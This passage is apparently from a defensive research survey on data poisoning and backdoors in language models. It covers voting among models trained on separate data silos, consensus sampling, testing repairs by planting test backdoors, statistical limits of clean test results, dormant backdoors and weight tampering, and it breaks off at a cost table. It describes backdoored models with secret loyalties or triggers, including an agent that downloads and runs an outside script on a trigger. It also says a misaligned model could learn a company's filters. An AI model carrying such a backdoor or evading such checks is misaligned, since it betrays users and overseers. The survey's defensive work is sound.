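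### The accuracy lost by splitting the data

Each model learns from only a fraction of the data, and voting makes up for only some of the loss. On the small images of CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's vote was right 70.2% of the time with 50 parts, 55.7% with 250 and 44.5% with 1,000. Going from 50 to 250 parts also weakened the guarantee. Half the test images had a correct answer certified against 9 changes with 50 parts, but against only 5 with 250, because weaker models disagree more and the vote margins shrink. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn. With 1,200 parts, accuracy on them was still 95.9%, and half the test images had a correct answer certified against 448 changes. In the ImageNet experiment, splitting the data 16 ways cut accuracy from 52.5% to 18.3%.

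As a rule of thumb, Wang and Feizi suggest that the maximum number of silos is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the amount of data one model needs to do the job well. A developer can estimate that amount by training a few models on small fractions of the data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the same ratio limits every defence. Under the conjecture, if even the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples, no method that trains on $N$ examples can tolerate more than some constant times $N/n$ poisoned ones. If the conjecture holds, partition voting with the most efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Refinements such as the one in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), which reuses each example in several models, can then improve only the constant.

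Large language models need a lot of data, so the ratio is small for them. Splitting 100 trillion tokens into 250 silos leaves 400 billion in each, enough for a 20-billion-parameter model at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. A vote among such models would probably be much less capable than one model trained on everything. With five silos, each model could train on 20 trillion tokens, but poisoning three silos could overturn even a unanimous vote.

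The loss of accuracy is much smaller if the developer trusts most of what the models learn from. Levine and Feizi also considered attackers who can change only the labels on images. Every model can then learn general features from all the unlabelled images, and only the labels are divided into silos. With 1,000 silos, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.5% to 89.0%, with a median certificate of 392 changed labels. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to start from one trusted pretrained model and divide only the post-training data into silos.

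### Splitting by source

A random split is a poor choice if the attacker controls one supplier, because that supplier's data would go into every silo. If each silo contains only one supplier's data, the attacker reaches one silo, however many examples they poison. The outcome of the 170 to 60 vote would then stay the same even if the attacker controlled 54 suppliers.

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, show how much a learner gains from knowing which examples came from which source. As long as fewer than half the sources are corrupt, some learner can get as close as it likes to the lowest achievable error, given enough data from each source. Let $\alpha$ be the share of corrupt sources, $h$ the number of honest ones, and $m$ the number of examples from each. Let $s(m)$ be how far an error measured on $m$ examples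 can be from the true error. Leaving out some terms for the confidence level, the learner's error exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most about

$$2s(hm)+6\alpha\,s(m).$$

The first term is the excess error the learner would have with only the honest data. The second is the excess error added by not knowing which sources are honest. If two of ten sources are corrupt, each source has 10,000 examples, and $s(m)=1/\sqrt m$, the excess error is about 0.7% + 1.2% = 1.9%. It halves if each source supplies four times as much data. If the developer pools the data instead, a fifth of the pool is corrupt, and Kearns and Li's limit on the error is 25% however much data there is. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that merging all the sources and then applying a robust training method can't match their result.

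Intuitively, two honest sources look more alike as they grow, so a corrupt source either stands out or stays close enough to the honest ones to do little harm. Each source therefore has to be large, and adding more small sources may not help.

The theorem assumes that all the honest sources draw from the same distribution, which is far from true of, say, news articles and computer code. It also bounds only the average error, so a corrupt source could behave honestly except on a rare trigger and barely raise that average. A vote among the sources' models handles this better because its certificate applies to each input separately, including inputs that contain the trigger.

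Voting by source works only if the developer has several sources for every skill. If only one supplier provides legal documents, then on legal questions the other models will outvote the one model trained on those documents. Post-training data suit this method better than pretraining data because companies often order them from several vendors for the same task.

### Splitting by time

Wang and Feizi's *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* splits the training data by arrival time. It trains one model in each period on the data from the latest $n$ periods, and the most recent models vote. An attack that lasts $\tau$ periods can affect at most $\tau+n-1$ models, no matter how much poison it adds.

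For example, suppose 24 monthly models vote 18 to 4 for an answer. If each model trained on one month of data, a six-month attack can change at most six votes, so the answer still wins by at least 12 to 10. If each model trained on three months, the same attack can affect eight models and could make the answer lose 10 to 12.

They tested this by having a classifier sort about 192,000 HuffPost headlines into 41 news categories. With 24 models, each trained on one month of data, the method lost very little accuracy. For a sizeable share of the headlines, the answer was provably safe from attacks that had begun no more than 8 to 11 months earlier, or that had lasted no more than 6 to 9 months.

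This could help with the problem of deciding which checkpoint to go back to. The developer doesn't have to know when an attack happened, only that it was short compared with the period the models cover. The extra training is modest, since each update requires one new model and the old ones stay in use. But an attacker who has been adding poison for years would affect most of the models. The dates must also be ones the attacker can't forge, such as the day the developer first stored a document, rather than the date printed on a web page.

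The models' knowledge also ages. A single classifier was right on world news 59% of the time when trained on the latest month of headlines, but only 26% when trained on the latest twelve months. The older models would outvote the newer ones on any recent event. A language model needs far more than a month of text to learn to write, so developers would probably have to use a shared base model and split only the later training by time.

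### Voting on text, one token at a time

The models in an ensemble classifier can vote because they all choose from the same short list of labels. But if 250 language models each write an essay, no two essays will match. Ghitu and Wicker therefore make the models vote on each token, and every model continues from the text with the winning token added. The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate for any of its tokens, so it tends to shrink as the passage gets longer.

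This gave strong guarantees for tool use, where answering is much like choosing from a list. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples into 500 silos of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The copies voted on which of 150 tools to call, and the vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to make the system call a different tool. Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, instead of the 0.3 seconds one model takes.

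The guarantees for open-ended text were much weaker. With preference data split into 20 silos, the basic certificate covered only about the first six tokens of a reply against one poisoned pair, and less than one token on average against nine. But a developer may only need the reply to avoid a particular harmful text, rather than stay exactly the same. By that standard, the guarantee covered about 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned pair and 8 or 9 against nine.

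The vote again did better in practice than its certificate guaranteed. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference pairs so that models would work a chosen subject, such as Tesla, into their replies. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on a single model and at most 5.8% of the time against the 20 silos.

### Accepting only replies that several models could have written

Requiring models to agree word for word is unnecessarily strict. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, ask instead whether several models could plausibly have written the same reply. Their method takes $k$ models, of which the developer believes at least $s$ are safe, without knowing which. It works as follows:

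1. Pick a model at random and have it write a reply $y$.
2. Compute the probability that each model would have written $y$, and sort these from smallest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to largest, $p_{(k)}(y)$.
3. Accept the reply with probability
$$\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_{(i)}(y)}.$$
4. If it isn't accepted, start again. After $R$ failed attempts, give no answer.

If only a backdoored model would write a certain reply, the smallest probabilities are close to zero, so the reply almost never gets through. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under any definition of harmful, the chance of a harmful reply is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models. An attacker has to plant a backdoor in more than $k-s$ of the models to get it past this defense.

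The drawback is that the system sometimes refuses to answer. How often depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is 1 if they give every reply the same probability and 0 if they never write the same thing. With three models, two of them safe and with an overlap of 0.2, the chance of no answer is at most $0.9^R$, which is just under 1% when $R=44$. With the same $R$, if the two safe models each write a harmful reply once in a million requests, the system does so at most 44 times in a million, even if the attacker fully controls the third model.

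The method protects less well against a secret loyalty than against a password that triggers outrageous output. Kalai and colleagues show that the compromised models can affect only which of $R$ replies from the safe models comes out, or whether any does. With $R=44$, a secretly loyal model might therefore bias the choice towards whichever of 44 honest replies most favours its politician. An honest model could have written any of these replies, but the bias could add up over many conversations.

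Long replies are the main obstacle. Small differences in style accumulate, and the overlap can shrink exponentially with length, so even honest models almost never agree. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a more useful variant that sometimes returns one of the rejected replies instead of refusing, but a developer who suspects a backdoor may prefer the refusal. Kalai and colleagues suggest training models to overlap more, or using the method where answers are short and tightly specified.

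### Combining the silos into one model

Running many models for every request takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to end up with one. The simplest way is to merge the models by averaging their weights, but this dilutes a planted behaviour without blocking it. As a simpler illustration using predictions, suppose one of four models gives the attacker's response a probability of 90% and the others give it almost none. The average is still about 22%, whereas the minimum is almost zero.

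In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each source's data. They then use the copies together to rewrite the response to every training prompt, scoring each possible next token by the lowest probability that any copy gives it. Finally, they train a fresh copy of the base model on the rewritten responses. In one test, two sources both taught the model to end its replies with a joke, but each also taught it to begin with a different odd word. The final model ended 94% of its replies with a joke and never used either odd word. Merging the copies' weights instead preserved more of the unwanted behaviour, and consensus sampling on whole replies refused every request because no complete reply was likely under both copies.

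A stricter rule also compares the copies with the base model and changes a token's score only if every copy moves it in the same direction. With this rule, the final model gave bad medical advice in only 2.5–5.0% of replies, even when three of the four copies had trained on bad advice. But the rule also lets a single source block something useful. When one of the four sources left out the jokes, they disappeared completely from the final model's replies. Requiring only three copies to agree brought them back in 104 of 128 replies, but in the medical test the same threshold let bad advice into 36 of 80 replies when three copies had learned it. To choose the threshold, the developer has to guess in advance how many sources an attacker could control.

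Narang and colleagues did not test their procedure against a planted password, but it looks promising for that case. The poisoned source's prompts would contain the password. When the copies rewrite the responses to those prompts, the ones trained on other sources should not support the planted response. The final model would then train on the password paired with normal answers, even though nobody had identified the password. Researchers should test this, including against attackers who know how the procedure works.

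*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) keeps the silos separate inside one model, so that organisations can contribute without handing over their data. Everyone starts from the same public model. Each organisation trains its own expert, a replaceable part of the network, alongside a frozen copy of the public one. A component called a router then selects which experts process each token. If an organisation withdraws, the developer deletes its expert, and nothing trained on its data remains.

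The loss of ability from training separately was moderate. With four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 on a range of benchmarks, compared with 51.5 for a similar model trained on all the data together, 42.2 for the best result from averaging weights, and 36.9 for the public model alone. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks.

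Being able to drop an expert from FlexOlmo without retraining helps a developer who learns later that one supplier was compromised. It offers less protection before then, because the model doesn't choose answers by a vote among experts, and the router could send a triggered request straight to the poisoned one. A developer could run important requests several times, leaving out a different expert each time, and check whether the answer depends entirely on one of them. FlexOlmo wasn't designed for this, and an answer may also depend on one expert because only that expert learned the relevant information.

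### Poison that reaches every silo

All of these methods fail if the silos share the poison, so using silos in post-training doesn't protect against poison introduced earlier. In Ghitu and Wicker's experiments, all the silos start from the same pretrained model. A backdoor in that model, like the one in the command-line agent, could make all 500 copies give the attacker's answer. The vote would then be unanimous and the certificate as large as possible. The stricter rule of Narang and colleagues has the same problem, because it falls back on the base model whenever the copies disagree.

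Separate pretraining runs would avoid a shared base model, but they require much more data, and the same poison could still reach several of them. Popular web pages get copied to many sites. Several vendors may hire the same contractors or generate data with the same language model, and one attacker can pose as several vendors. Developers can reduce the problem by putting near-duplicates and related suppliers into the same silo, but this leaves fewer silos and therefore a smaller certificate. An insider is harder to deal with, because someone who can edit the training code or the program that counts the votes doesn't need to poison any silo's data.

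Data silos therefore work best against an outsider or a corrupt supplier who can reach only a minority of the sources. They suit short, checkable decisions, such as which tool an agent should call, better than long writing. They may be enough for a company whose main worry is an agent that runs a malicious command. The company could have one strong model write the plan and have models trained on separate silos vote on whether to approve each command.

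### Keeping methods secret

In the note for Forethought, Davidson argues for keeping methods secret because an attacker gains so much by practising against the developer's own filter or audit. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the designs an attacker might try. An attacker with one attempt will probably fail and may get caught. An attacker who can privately test 500 unrelated designs has a $1-0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%, chance of finding at least one that passes. The attacker only needs to see the filter's verdicts, not its code. A company would therefore have to restrict and log who runs its filters and audits, as well as who reads about them.

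Davidson presents this as a hypothesis and proposes a test. The defenders choose their methods and keep them unchanged, while the attackers get more and more advantages until they succeed. The attackers can first insert large amounts of poison, then also practise against the defenders' methods, and finally also look inside the model during training. If they succeed only once they can practise, secrecy is worth its drawbacks. If they succeed without practising, hiding the existing methods won't protect the company, and it needs better ones.

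The experiments already described give mixed support for secrecy. Khilar's test failed against an attacker who knew the test, which supports keeping methods secret. Secrecy would have helped little against Draganov and colleagues' poison, which the filters missed anyway. Partition voting doesn't need secrecy, since Ghitu and Wicker's certificates hold even if the attacker knows the dataset, the model's design and every training setting.

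The main argument against secrecy is that fewer people look for flaws in a secret method. The weakness in Khilar's test is known only because someone attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. A company may trust its audit far too much if nobody outside has examined it, and outsiders can't tell whether a clean result from it means anything.

A sensible compromise is to publish how a method works and keep secret only the details that are easy to change. For data silos, these would be the random weights in the hash function. For an audit, they could be the exact prompts and thresholds. For the repair that plants known triggers, they could be the triggers. If the details leak, the company can replace them. It could also let outside experts attack a complete copy of the system, then change the details before using it. This protects less than full secrecy would, because an attacker who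 knows the general method can build an imitation and practise on it. How much protection remains depends on whether poison that passes the imitation also passes the real filter.

Methods are hardest to keep secret from a misaligned AI system, because a company that uses its own models to write and run its filters can't hide the details from those models. To keep a method secret from a suspect model, staff would have to develop it without that model's help and keep it out of any code, documents or training data that the model or its successors will see.

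## Testing the repaired model

After any of these repairs, the developer can't measure how often the attacker's trigger works, because only the attacker knows what the trigger is. The best substitute is to plant other backdoors in copies of the suspect model, repair the copies in the same way, and measure how often the planted triggers still work. The results are only indirect evidence about the attacker's backdoor.

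### Running a blind test

Lamerton and Roger describe an earlier auditing exercise in which red teams trained hidden objectives into models and blue teams tried to detect them. A test of a repair can divide the work in a similar way:

1. The planting team copies the suspect model several times, plants a different backdoor in each copy, and checks that each one works. It leaves one copy unaltered.
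2. The repair team receives the copies but doesn't learn the triggers or the planted behaviours. It chooses every setting, including when to stop training, using only clean data.
3. The repair team repairs one set of copies and gives an identical set the same amount of plain fine-tuning.
4. The planting team tests every copy, with and without the triggers, on prompts that nobody used for planting or repair. It measures capability at the same time.

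The repair team must work without knowing the attack, because a repair can seem much less damaging when its settings are chosen using that knowledge. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) studied repairs of image classifiers, including one that disables suspicious neurons up to some threshold. The benchmark they examined sets that threshold by checking the attack success rate, which a real developer can't see. When they used a rule that ignored the attack success rate, the repair lowered a never-poisoned model's accuracy by 6.44 points instead of 2.49.

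Repairing the unaltered copy shows how much the repair harms performance when there is nothing to remove, which matters to a developer who only suspects poisoning. In the main experiment by Xu and colleagues, plain fine-tuning lowered a never-poisoned classifier's performance by 0.13 points, while the most damaging repair that left it usable lowered it by 5.70. An unaltered copy of a suspect model is a weaker control, since it may contain the attacker's backdoor.

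The plain fine-tuning baseline separates the effect of the repair from the effect of more training. Xu and colleagues found that, for three of the benchmark's sixteen attacks, the learning rate never dropped as it should have, so the poisoned models were undertrained. Several repairs therefore seemed to improve accuracy, but the gain came from finishing the training.

Attack success and capability belong in the same report, for instance as the trade-off curve described earlier. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that fewer than half reported accuracy on clean inputs. They also re-tested some of the defences, and on ImageNet only one stopped the attacks and kept accuracy high. The rest left the backdoor working or ruined the classifier.

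### Choosing the test backdoors

Abad and colleagues recommend varied tests over a large number of tests. In their review, researchers had evaluated more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small images, while only about 20% of the papers used the more difficult ImageNet. Only about 58% of the defences had been tested against an attacker who knew the defence. Tests should also include simple attacks, because a defence that stops difficult ones can still fail on them. In one of their experiments, one of the oldest and simplest attacks still worked 93.8% of the time against a defence.

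*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) is a recent example with language models. The researchers planted three behaviours with two types of trigger in a Gemma and a Qwen model, both with about 4 billion parameters, and planted some of them by training all the weights instead of a small add-on. That is a sensible minimum, but a developer worried about a sophisticated attacker needs harder cases as well:

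- **Natural triggers and open-ended behaviour.** In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), an AI agent wrote natural-looking triggers and poisoned examples for behaviours such as biased recommendations. None of the repairs that the researchers tried fully suppressed these backdoors.
- **Backdoors in different parts of the network.** *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test of two removal methods on a backdoor in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. Neither method removed it reliably.
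- **Backdoors from pretraining.** In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), researchers suggest that these may use the model's normal machinery, so a method that looks for unusual activity could miss them. They studied the Gaperon models described earlier, which a developer could also use for a trial run.
- **Conditional loyalties.** Lamerton and Roger trained their models on about 60,000 conversations, many of which taught the model not to act on the loyalty when the politician or the situation was wrong. A model trained without those counterexamples also showed the behaviour in 19% of conversations about other politicians, compared with at most 1% for the full versions. A hastily made test loyalty would therefore be easier to notice, and perhaps easier to correct, than a careful attacker's.

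If the repair works by planting known triggers and training them out, the test backdoors must use different triggers, because Bouger and colleagues found that removal carries over to some triggers but not others.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the repaired model fails on a share $p$ of inputs. The chance that $n$ independent tests all come back clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

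$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to public safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts would get through 313 prompts without a failure 73% of the time, and a test would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million prompts without a failure.

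The limit applies only to the kind of input that the testers sampled. In Lamerton and Roger's failed audits, the auditors made 30 attempts with each technique, for each model and level of knowledge. Thirty clean attempts give an upper limit of about 10%, yet the loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met its condition. Both figures are correct because the auditors' prompts did not meet that condition.

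Ordinary prompts also reveal very little about a rare trigger, because they seldom contain it. If a share $q$ of requests contains the trigger, $n$ tests without a failure show only that the trigger's success rate is below about $3/(nq)$. With 3,000 requests and a trigger that appears in one of every 10 million, this limit is 10,000. Since a success rate can never exceed 1, the test has shown nothing about the trigger.

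Testers can plant backdoors with known triggers and check whether the repair removes them, but the number of backdoors matters as well as the number of prompts. Three thousand clean tests of one planted trigger are good evidence that the repair removed that backdoor, but little evidence that it would remove another. If the repair removes all of 20 planted backdoors, the 95% upper limit on the share of such backdoors that would survive is about 14%. To lower the limit to 1%, the repair would have to remove all of about 300. Either limit applies to the attacker's backdoor only if that backdoor resembles a random draw from the kinds that the planting team used.

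Repeating the same attack also helps, because results vary by chance. Hu and colleagues planted their rare-string trigger in three 4-billion-parameter models, changing only the random seed. After all the clean training, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 3.8% of prompts in one model and 20.0% in another.

### One attempt or many

Even if a trigger works only 8% of the time after a repair, an attacker would succeed within 32 attempts about 93% of the time if all prompts were alike, by the earlier formula $1-(1-p)^{32}$.

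A trigger's success rate can vary widely across real prompts. In one of Hu and colleagues' rare-string runs, the trigger worked in 3.96% of single attempts. It worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of prompts, compared with the roughly 73% expected if every prompt had the same success rate. On the prompts where it worked, the model issued the attacker's command in about one attempt in five.

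The rate over many attempts doesn't determine the single-attempt rate either. The file-path trigger's rate was 92.7% over 32 attempts and 50.9% on a single attempt. If all the prompts had been equally susceptible, a single-attempt rate of 8% would have been enough to produce the 92.7%. A test should therefore report both rates, and preferably the rate for each prompt.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use those separate rates to predict failures in a much larger deployment. If request $i$ produces the bad behaviour with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ requests is

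$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Much of this risk often comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability for each test request, fit a curve to the ten highest, and extend it to a larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. If no test request contains the trigger, the ten highest probabilities provide no information about it.

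If a planted backdoor has a fixed response, the team can also calculate the probability of that response directly from the model, as Jones and colleagues did for particular harmful sentences. Suppose a repair lowers the probability from 90% to one in 100,000, while in the unaltered copy it is one in a trillion. A few thousand sampled replies would probably not include the response, but the team would see from the calculation that some of the backdoor remains.

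### Repairs that only look complete

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) showed that repaired image classifiers could pass the usual test and still retain much of a backdoor. The researchers started with classifiers that several repair methods had brought down to very low attack success rates, then briefly trained each one on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. After two of the best repairs, the attack success rate rose back to about 82% and 85% on average. Classifiers that had never been poisoned hardly learned the backdoor from the same training.

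One repair did survive the brief retraining. Min and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on images that contained the real trigger and had correct labels. The attack's average success rate was 1.34% after the repair and only 2.22% after the retraining. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't use this repair, but it shows that thorough removal is possible.

To find out why the ordinary repairs failed, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired classifier with those of the poisoned one. After an ordinary repair, the backdoor started to return when about half of the mixture came from the poisoned classifier. After the repair with the real trigger, it started to return only when the poisoned classifier made up more than 80% of the mixture. The ordinary repairs had apparently left the weights too close to the poisoned ones. Min and colleagues then designed a repair that uses a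 reconstructed trigger and pushes the weights further away, and it held up almost as well as the repair with the real trigger. Reconstructing triggers is much harder in language models, where gradient searches tend to find generic jailbreaks instead.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar result for a 7-billion-parameter model that describes images. After two older repairs, 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate. After a newer repair, OrthoPurify, which removes particular directions from the weights, the rate rose much more slowly. The comparison didn't include a never-poisoned model, so some of the rise may have come from learning the backdoor anew rather than recovering the old one. This is a serious possibility because Sanderson and colleagues planted a working backdoor in a language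 model with only 90 altered examples.

A developer can test the repaired copies by training them and the unaltered copy on a few poisoned examples, then comparing how quickly each learns the planted behaviour. If a repaired copy learns it much faster than the unaltered copy, the repair probably left part of the backdoor in place.

Other backdoors return without any new poisoned data. Pirate training left a backdoor dormant in 70-billion-parameter models, and ordinary training brought it back. An attacker can also design a backdoor to stay dormant until somebody fine-tunes the model. *Watch your steps* (2025) demonstrated this in language models, and Li, Wang and colleagues demonstrated it in image models in *Dormant Backdoor*. Their trigger worked less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% of the time afterwards, on five datasets. These attackers controlled the model's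 weights, so the results matter most to a developer who suspects an insider or started from someone else's model. It is less clear whether an attacker could do the same by poisoning data alone.

It is also hard to predict which training will activate a dormant backdoor. In *All-in-One* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a compromised Llama 3.1 8B model on two harmless datasets, although they hadn't designed the attack to respond to fine-tuning. With programming examples, the hidden behaviour either never appeared or appeared briefly at a low rate. With Wikipedia text, one version of the attack reached a 93% success rate within 100 training steps, and the rate stayed high.

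The team should test the repaired model after the last change to its weights. If the model passes the tests and the developer then adds another round of safety training, merges in an add-on or compresses the weights to save memory, the earlier results are for a different model from the one users will get. The team has to make the same change to the copies with planted backdoors before testing them again. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the team should also fine-tune the copies on several kinds of ordinary data, because a harmless result with one kind doesn't rule out a harmful result with another.

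### What these tests cannot show

Testing with planted backdoors cannot set a limit for a trigger unlike any of them, however many are planted. The 14% figure is valid only if the planting team could have chosen the attacker's backdoor, and an attacker who knows what developers usually plant has a reason to choose something else. Including people from outside the company in the planting team might bring in more possibilities, but nobody can calculate how many the team would still miss.

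A loyalty that is always active has no trigger to add or remove, so the test needs a standard for what an impartial model would do. That standard is hard to set. Lamerton and Roger had models questioned by an automated auditor that knew exactly who the politician was and what the condition was. The smallest loyal model showed behaviour that looked loyal in 40% of 20 audits, while the same model without the loyalty training did so in 70%.

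A slight bias also takes many questions to detect. Suppose an impartial model would recommend each of two companies half the time, and a loyal one recommends the company it favours 52% of the time. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 3,900 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer also has to guess which company to ask about, and there may be good reasons for an impartial model to recommend one of them more often. If the loyal model can recognise the test and answer impartially during it, asking more questions won't help.

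## What each repair requires once the model is deployed

Each repair relies on an advantage that someone has to maintain, so a repaired model can pass every test at release and lose its protection a month later. Part of that work may fall to the deployer, another company that runs the model for its own staff or customers. The deployer often writes the system prompt and sometimes also holds the weights.

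| Repair | What must stay true | Who has to keep it true |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning last, including training out planted triggers | Nobody alters or swaps the weights afterwards, and the developer repeats the repair and the tests after every update | The developer, and the deployer too if it hosts or fine-tunes the model |
| More clean data | Tamper-proof records show where all new training data came from | The developer and its data suppliers |
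| More compute | The developer renews the search budget as attackers improve | The developer |
| Voting among silos | Several models run on every query, and their training data stay apart | The developer separates the data, and whoever hosts the models pays to run them |
| Master password | The password is in every context, and attackers don't know it | Whoever writes the system prompt |
| Method secrecy | Few people know the methods, and the developer replaces any details that leak | The developer and any outside testers |

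### Keeping the repaired model in use

An attacker who can edit the weights after the repair can plant a new backdoor, and the edit can be tiny. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack called Lazarus, which plants a backdoor without any training by changing fewer than ten dormant neurons (components of the network that rarely activate). TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* gives the example of an 8-billion-parameter agent that was fixing a server. The agent worked normally for three turns, but when the server returned a "connection refused" error, it issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

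Tampering of this kind is easier to catch than data poisoning, because the developer has an untampered copy to compare with. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, changes if anyone alters the file at all. AI agents can help when there is no such copy. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier agents can identify anomalous edits to the weights. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the researcher behind Lazarus, says reliable detection requires the original weights. A repaired model should be compared with the version that passed the tests after the repair. The developer also has to delete or lock away the unrepaired copies, since an insider could put one back into service.

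The check has to cover everything the server loads. In a talk at an OWASP (2026) software security conference, researchers described a backdoor made of 136 kilobytes of new weights inserted between two layers of a Cisco security model. An add-on like this leaves the original weights unchanged, so a check of those weights alone would miss it.

Updates are a bigger problem, because the developer deliberately changes the weights and often trains on new data that nobody can vouch for. Suppose each monthly update has a 1% chance of introducing a backdoor, and each repair removes nine in ten backdoors. A developer who repairs the model after every update has about a 1.2% chance of having a working backdoor by the end of the year. If the developer repairs only the first version, the chance is about 10.6%, barely better than the 11.4% with no repair. These figures assume the months are independent,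 which is generous to the developer, since an attacker whose poison survived one repair can use the same design again.

Some updates change an agent's instructions and tools but not its weights. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) studies coding agents that test themselves on programming exercises and then rewrite their own instructions and tools. In case studies of three such agents, the researchers used poisoned exercises to push the agents towards changes that would make them write vulnerable code on unrelated tasks, and they concluded that the attack is feasible. A developer of such an agent should therefore keep the same records for benchmarks as for training data, and repeat the tests when the agent's tools change.

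### Keeping the other advantages

Records of origin have to identify the data themselves, not just their source. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, explains that large datasets are sometimes spread over many servers or web domains. An attacker who controls one of them can change its content, so a list of addresses that was safe last year may lead to poisoned data today. The developer therefore needs a hash of each file, made on the day the data were checked. Even perfect records can't show that the data are harmless. Similarly, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, notes that signatures, hashes and records of a model's ancestry improve transparency but don't establish that the model behaves safely.

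A compute advantage shrinks if attackers adapt and the search stays the same. For example, if the share of attackers who use single-token triggers falls from one in five to one in twenty, a perfect search that finds no such triggers lowers the probability of poisoning from 10% to about 9.5%, instead of the 8.2% calculated earlier. A renewed budget therefore has to cover new search methods as well as more runs of the old one.

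Silos can merge without anyone intending it. If the developer updates all the voting models on the same customer feedback, one poisoned batch reaches every voter. The same happens if one model generates training data for the rest.

A master password is hard to keep secret because it appears in every context, and users often manage to extract system prompts. An attacker who learns the password could poison the next update with a trigger that works even when the password is present. The developer could reduce this risk by choosing a new password for each update and having the serving software insert it, so that deployers never handle it. The software would also have to insert the password whenever an agent starts another copy of itself, because the copy has its own context.

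### Davidson's three levels of company security

Which of these conditions a company can meet depends on its security in general. Davidson's note for Forethought describes three levels, labelled Plan A to Plan C from strongest to weakest:

- **Audits only (Plan C).** The company audits the trained model but can't reliably stop someone from replacing a widely deployed model. Davidson suspected in January 2026 that frontier companies were at this level. An attacker there doesn't need data poisoning, and can fine-tune or prompt a copy to be disloyal and put it into service without an audit. No repair to the weights is dependable at this level, because the repaired weights may not be the ones in use.
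- **Weights protected (Plan B).** The company also prevents anyone from swapping in different weights or a different prompt. This level can support fine-tuning last, training out planted triggers, searches with extra compute, and a master password. Clean data can support a repair only if the set is small enough for people to write or check by hand.
- **Data tracked (Plan A).** The company also keeps tamper-proof records of all the data that go into training. It can then use clean data on a larger scale, return to a checkpoint from before a suspected attack, re-run training steps against a trusted record, and split data by source with some confidence that nobody has added the same poison to every silo.

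Method secrecy doesn't clearly belong to one level. Davidson suggests it as a possible extra measure under Plan A or Plan B. It helps little under Plan C, where the attacker can avoid the audit altogether.

Davidson considers Plan B a stopgap while a company builds the record-keeping for Plan A, and expects companies are more likely to be at Plan B than Plan A if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. The repairs Plan B supports are therefore more urgent, even though their guarantees are weaker. Moving to Plan A also doesn't repair a model the company has already trained. Records that start today don't cover last year's data, so the company would still have to repair the old model or retrain it on data it can trace.

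Even under Plan A, Davidson recommends extra caution with data generated partway through training. An attacker with access to the unfinished model might use it to design examples that look harmless but push the weights towards a hidden goal. Even with accurate records of where those examples came from, the developer would still have to decide whether to trust the source.

### The cost of repairing an agent every month

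Suppose a company runs a coding agent that handles 50 million requests a month at 2 cents each, which comes to $1 million. It spends another $500,000 a month on training the agent with new data. These figures are illustrative, as are the other assumptions:

- One short fine-tuning run, whether to plant a backdoor or to repair a copy, costs $5,000.
- The developer tests the repair with 20 planted backdoors. It runs each copy 192,000 times, which covers 3,000 prompts with 32 attempts each, with and without the trigger.
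- The repair needs 2,000 new clean examples a month, at $50 each to write and check.
- Three employees keep the data records and two control access to secret methods, at $20,000 a month each.
- A vote uses five models, each as expensive to run as the original.
- The master password makes each request 0.2% longer and 0.2% more expensive.

| Measure | Cost per monthly update | Added cost per request | Total per month |
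|---|---|---|---|
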